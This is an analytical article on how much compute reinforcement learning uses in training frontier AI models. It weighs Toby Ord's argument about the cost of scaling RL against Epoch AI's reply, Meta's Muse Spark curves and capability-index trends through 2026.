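These multiples apply to the final training run, which is a small part of what a company spends on research. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final runs of released models. Making those final runs 5.5 times as expensive would have raised the $5 billion total by 45% if all other spending had stayed the same. Spending on experiments would probably grow too, because developers need trial runs to make a larger RL stage work.

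### RL's share of training compute

The position of a model in the table above depends on a figure that few companies disclose. These are the documented cases and estimates.

| Model | RL compute relative to pre-training | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning (Microsoft) | Under 0.01% | Epoch AI's estimate in FLOP |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra (Nvidia) | Under 1% | Epoch AI's estimate in FLOP |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 3.75% | GPU-hours |
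| Olmo 3, 32 billion parameters | About 9% | GPU-hours, including some other late training |
| DeepSeek-R1 | About 20% | Epoch AI's estimate in FLOP |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | About 100% | Chart in the launch video, July 2025 |
| Composer 1.5 (Cursor) | Over 100% | Company statement, reported second-hand |

The first two models learned partly by imitating other models' written reasoning before RL, so their small RL stages are weak evidence of how much RL o1 or o3 needed.

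The two DeepSeek figures conflict. Khatri and colleagues get 3.75% by comparing about 100,000 GPU-hours of RL with the pre-training of the base model, DeepSeek-V3. Epoch AI estimated 20% for DeepSeek-R1, a related model with its own RL stages. It made that estimate before DeepSeek published the RL hours, by assuming that RL generated about 2 trillion tokens.

The choice of unit makes the conflict worse. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes that chips reach 5% to 20% of their peak speed during RL and 15% to 35% during pre-training. On those assumptions, 3.75% of the GPU-hours equals 0.5% to 5% of the FLOP. The published hours are better evidence than the token estimate, so DeepSeek's RL stage was probably much smaller than 20% of pre-training.

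The evidence for 2026 is thinner. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), an article on a consultancy's website, says that Cursor, which makes a programming tool, used more compute on RL for Composer 1.5 than was used to pre-train its base model. The article makes the same claim about all frontier laboratories, but they do not publish the figures needed to check it. Lambert also judges that RL now generally uses more compute than pre-training.

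Total compute is easier to find. Our World in Data gives an estimate of about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, the highest for any model. RL's share can't be worked out from this figure, because Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* defines training compute as pre-training and fine-tuning combined. About half the models in its data have no estimate, including many of the newest leading ones.

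### Epoch AI's reply

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026) agrees with Ord that RL improves performance largely through longer answers, and that extra inference compute often helps more than extra RL compute on tasks a model can already solve. It disputes the size of the RL penalty and how long the cost of inference will remain a burden.

Epoch AI considers a few points from graphs without numbered axes too little data to support a penalty figure like 10,000. It adds that better algorithms can change the slope. In a published comparison, the ScaleRL recipe improved more than twice as much per tenfold increase in compute as GRPO, the method behind DeepSeek-R1. Doubling the slope would close the gap between RL and inference in Ord's calculation.

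This comparison supports the general point better than the specific factor. The DeepSeek-style run became unstable, which explains part of its shallow slope. ScaleRL's large-batch run improved steeply only for a short stretch before levelling off. If it started from 30%, the fitted constants imply a gain of about 34 points per tenfold increase near its midpoint, twice o1's rate on a different test. Epoch AI notes that these runs used far less compute than o1 or o3.

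Epoch AI also suggests that OpenAI had little reason to use RL compute efficiently while it was a tiny part of the budget. Developers have since worked on better algorithms and more varied training tasks, and have put much of their RL effort into subjects other than mathematics and code.

Epoch AI estimates that the inference cost of reaching a given level of performance falls five- to tenfold a year. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, reaching about 27% took 43 million output tokens with OpenAI's o4-mini in April 2025 and 5 million with GPT-5.2 in December. The newer model's tokens cost more, so the cost fell about threefold over eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year. Cheaper chips, shorter reasoning and small models trained to imitate larger ones all contribute to the decline.

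Ord had argued in the forum discussion that ordinary users could not absorb the cost. Someone paying about $1 a day for a chatbot might accept $10, but a thousandfold increase in inference would raise the price to $1,000. At Epoch AI's rate, falling costs would cancel that increase in three to four years. At the rate Ord assumed, with efficiency improving about threefold a year, it would take just over six. Both rates are based on recent experience, and Epoch AI warns that its own may be too fast, because small imitative models tend to do better on benchmarks than elsewhere. Later evidence favours the faster rate. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, summarised Epoch AI research finding that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology.

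### Meta's curves for Muse Spark

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (April 2026) contains one of the few published sets of RL curves for a large commercial model. It reports that pass@1 and pass@16 on the training problems both rose log-linearly with the number of RL steps. Accuracy also rose smoothly on problems that the model did not see in training.

Meta interprets its results to mean that RL made the model more reliable without narrowing the range of its reasoning. The model's pass@16 rose, whereas several academic studies found that pass rates fell at large N. But most of those studies allowed hundreds of attempts or more, and Meta's curve covers problems the model trained on.

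The announcement's text gives RL compute only in steps. It does not give FLOP, GPU-hours, the number and length of attempts per step, or RL's share of total training compute. According to *Life After Llama*, Meta also did not disclose the parameter count, architecture or training data. Nobody outside Meta can therefore place Muse Spark on Ord's graph or calculate what ten times more RL would cost.

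The number of training steps is also a poor measure of compute. If attempts lengthen in proportion to the number of steps, as they did for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 10 times as many steps use about 100 times the compute, so the slope per tenfold increase in compute is half the slope per tenfold increase in steps. Muse Spark's results are harder to correct because its compute per step probably rose, fell and rose again. Meta penalised long reasoning during RL, and on some tests, including AIME, the model first improved by reasoning for longer, then learned to solve problems with far fewer tokens, and then lengthened its answers again.

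A log-linear trend over a limited range also doesn't show how far RL can improve a model. Meta's report does provide evidence that a large RL run can stay stable and that its gains carry over to new problems.

### Scoring the forecasts

Josh You forecast RL compute for Epoch AI in May 2025, five months before Ord's essay. The forecast started from the fact that o3 used ten times o1's RL compute and came out four months later. If developers kept multiplying RL compute by ten every three to five months, it would catch up with total training compute within about a year. After that, it could grow only as fast as the total, about fourfold a year, and progress in reasoning models might slow too. The Lowdown Blog's *AI Reasoning Model Gains May Slow By 2026 Due To Costs, Computing* (2025) mistakenly reported these rates of compute growth as growth in performance.

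The timing was good. Only two months later, xAI's chart showed RL using as much compute as pre-training, and according to Lambert other developers had followed by 2026. The later slowdown in compute growth is also plausible. Epoch AI put the largest training runs of May 2025 above 10^26 FLOP, so GPT-6 Astra's 9.4 × 10^26 is at most a 9.4-fold increase over 16 months, or 5.4-fold a year. Once RL made up a large part of total training compute, it could not have kept growing tenfold every few months while the total grew at this rate.

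Progress did not slow after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Epoch AI calculates that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. The index combines many benchmarks into one score, on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 and GPT-5 has 150.

| Released | Record-setting model | Index score |
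|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | o1-mini | 136.6 |
| December 2024 | o1 | 142.7 |
| April 2025 | o3 | 147.1 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 150.3 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 169 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 |

The best score rose by 13.7 points in the 13 months before Ord's essay and by 23.7 in the 13 months after it. It would have reached about 166 by November 2026 at 14 points a year, and about 157 at the older rate of 6. Bogaart and colleagues caution that Claude Fable 5.2's score is a single data point. Epoch AI also changed its scoring method in autumn 2026, which moved strong models' scores by about one point on average, and GPT-6 Astra's score went from 166 to 169. These changes are too small to explain the acceleration.

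Ord forecast that cheap RL scaling was nearly over. Ord expected perhaps one more jump beyond GPT-5 from ten times more RL, and in the November revision "another jump or two" from 10 or 100 times more. In the forum discussion, Ord also offered a more general view, secondary to the main claim, that AI progress would slow as compute scaling contributed less.

o3, trained with ten times more RL than o1, scored 4.4 points higher on the index, and GPT-5 scored 2.9 points higher than o3. Two more 4.4-point gains would have raised the record from 150 to about 159. GPT-5.5 Pro passed 159 in April 2026, and Claude Fable 5.2 is 15 points above it. By this rough check, Ord's secondary forecast of slower progress has failed so far.

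The forecast about scaling RL with little extra compute is harder to judge. The arithmetic remains correct: a company that already uses as much compute for RL as for pre-training has to multiply its total compute by 5.5 to do ten times as much RL. No company has disclosed how much RL compute its 2026 models used, so outsiders can't tell whether the models' large gains came from a modest increase in RL, which would contradict Ord's slope, or from something else. When commenters in the forum discussion questioned the statement that RL was "nearing its effective limit", Ord conceded that it came across more strongly than he intended.

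### Several causes at once

Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, argue that the largest improvements come from scaling RL, and that companies are focusing on it while they continue to refine pre-training. Progress sped up when reasoning models arrived, which fits this view, but other changes arrived at the same time.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested several growth curves on four measures of progress and found strong evidence of acceleration on three. Two straight lines described the data best, one for reasoning models and one for other models, with the reasoning line two to three times as steep. Epoch AI declined to attribute the faster progress to RL alone, because developers also began scaling inference compute and training models to write out long reasoning within the same few months.

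The fourth measure, a test called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers have not aimed recent RL at such conditions. The other three measures mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers and RL is easiest to apply. One would expect this pattern if RL matters a great deal in the subjects it targets. However, we can't use it to distinguish the effect of RL compute from that of better training problems, and WeirdML V2 has only about a year of results from before reasoning models.

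Ord's essays assume that pre-training had stalled, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative version of the argument cites GPT-4.5, which used ten times more pre-training compute than its predecessor and which OpenAI soon retired. GPT-6 Astra's total compute suggests that pre-training has grown again. Ord put pre-training in o3's generation at around 10^25 FLOP. Even if RL took 90% of GPT-6 Astra's compute, the remaining 9.4 × 10^25 FLOP would be about nine times that. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits work on pre-training, RL and alignment together.

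Training has also become more compute-efficient. Meta reports that its new pre-training method matches the capabilities of its previous model, Llama 4 Maverick, with less than a tenth of the compute. Muse Spark scored 152.6 on the index and Maverick 133.0, but Meta changed the pre-training, the RL and the amount of reasoning between them, so the gain can't be attributed to any one change.

Companies have also spent heavily on RL environments, the simulated tasks in which models practise and receive scores. Barber and Denain cite a report in *The Information* that Anthropic discussed spending over $1 billion on them in a year. With more varied and better-graded tasks, the same RL compute can improve a model more.

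The index also has limits as a measure of how much RL improves models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. GPT-6 Astra's lead was also uneven. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, found that it set a record on mathematics benchmarks but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 on software ones.

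To isolate the effect of RL compute, a developer would have to train one base model with several different amounts of RL and test each version at the same answer length. Cursor came close with Composer 1.5, increasing RL twentyfold on an unchanged base model, according to Digital Applied. Publishing scores at matched answer lengths from a run like that would test Ord's slope directly.
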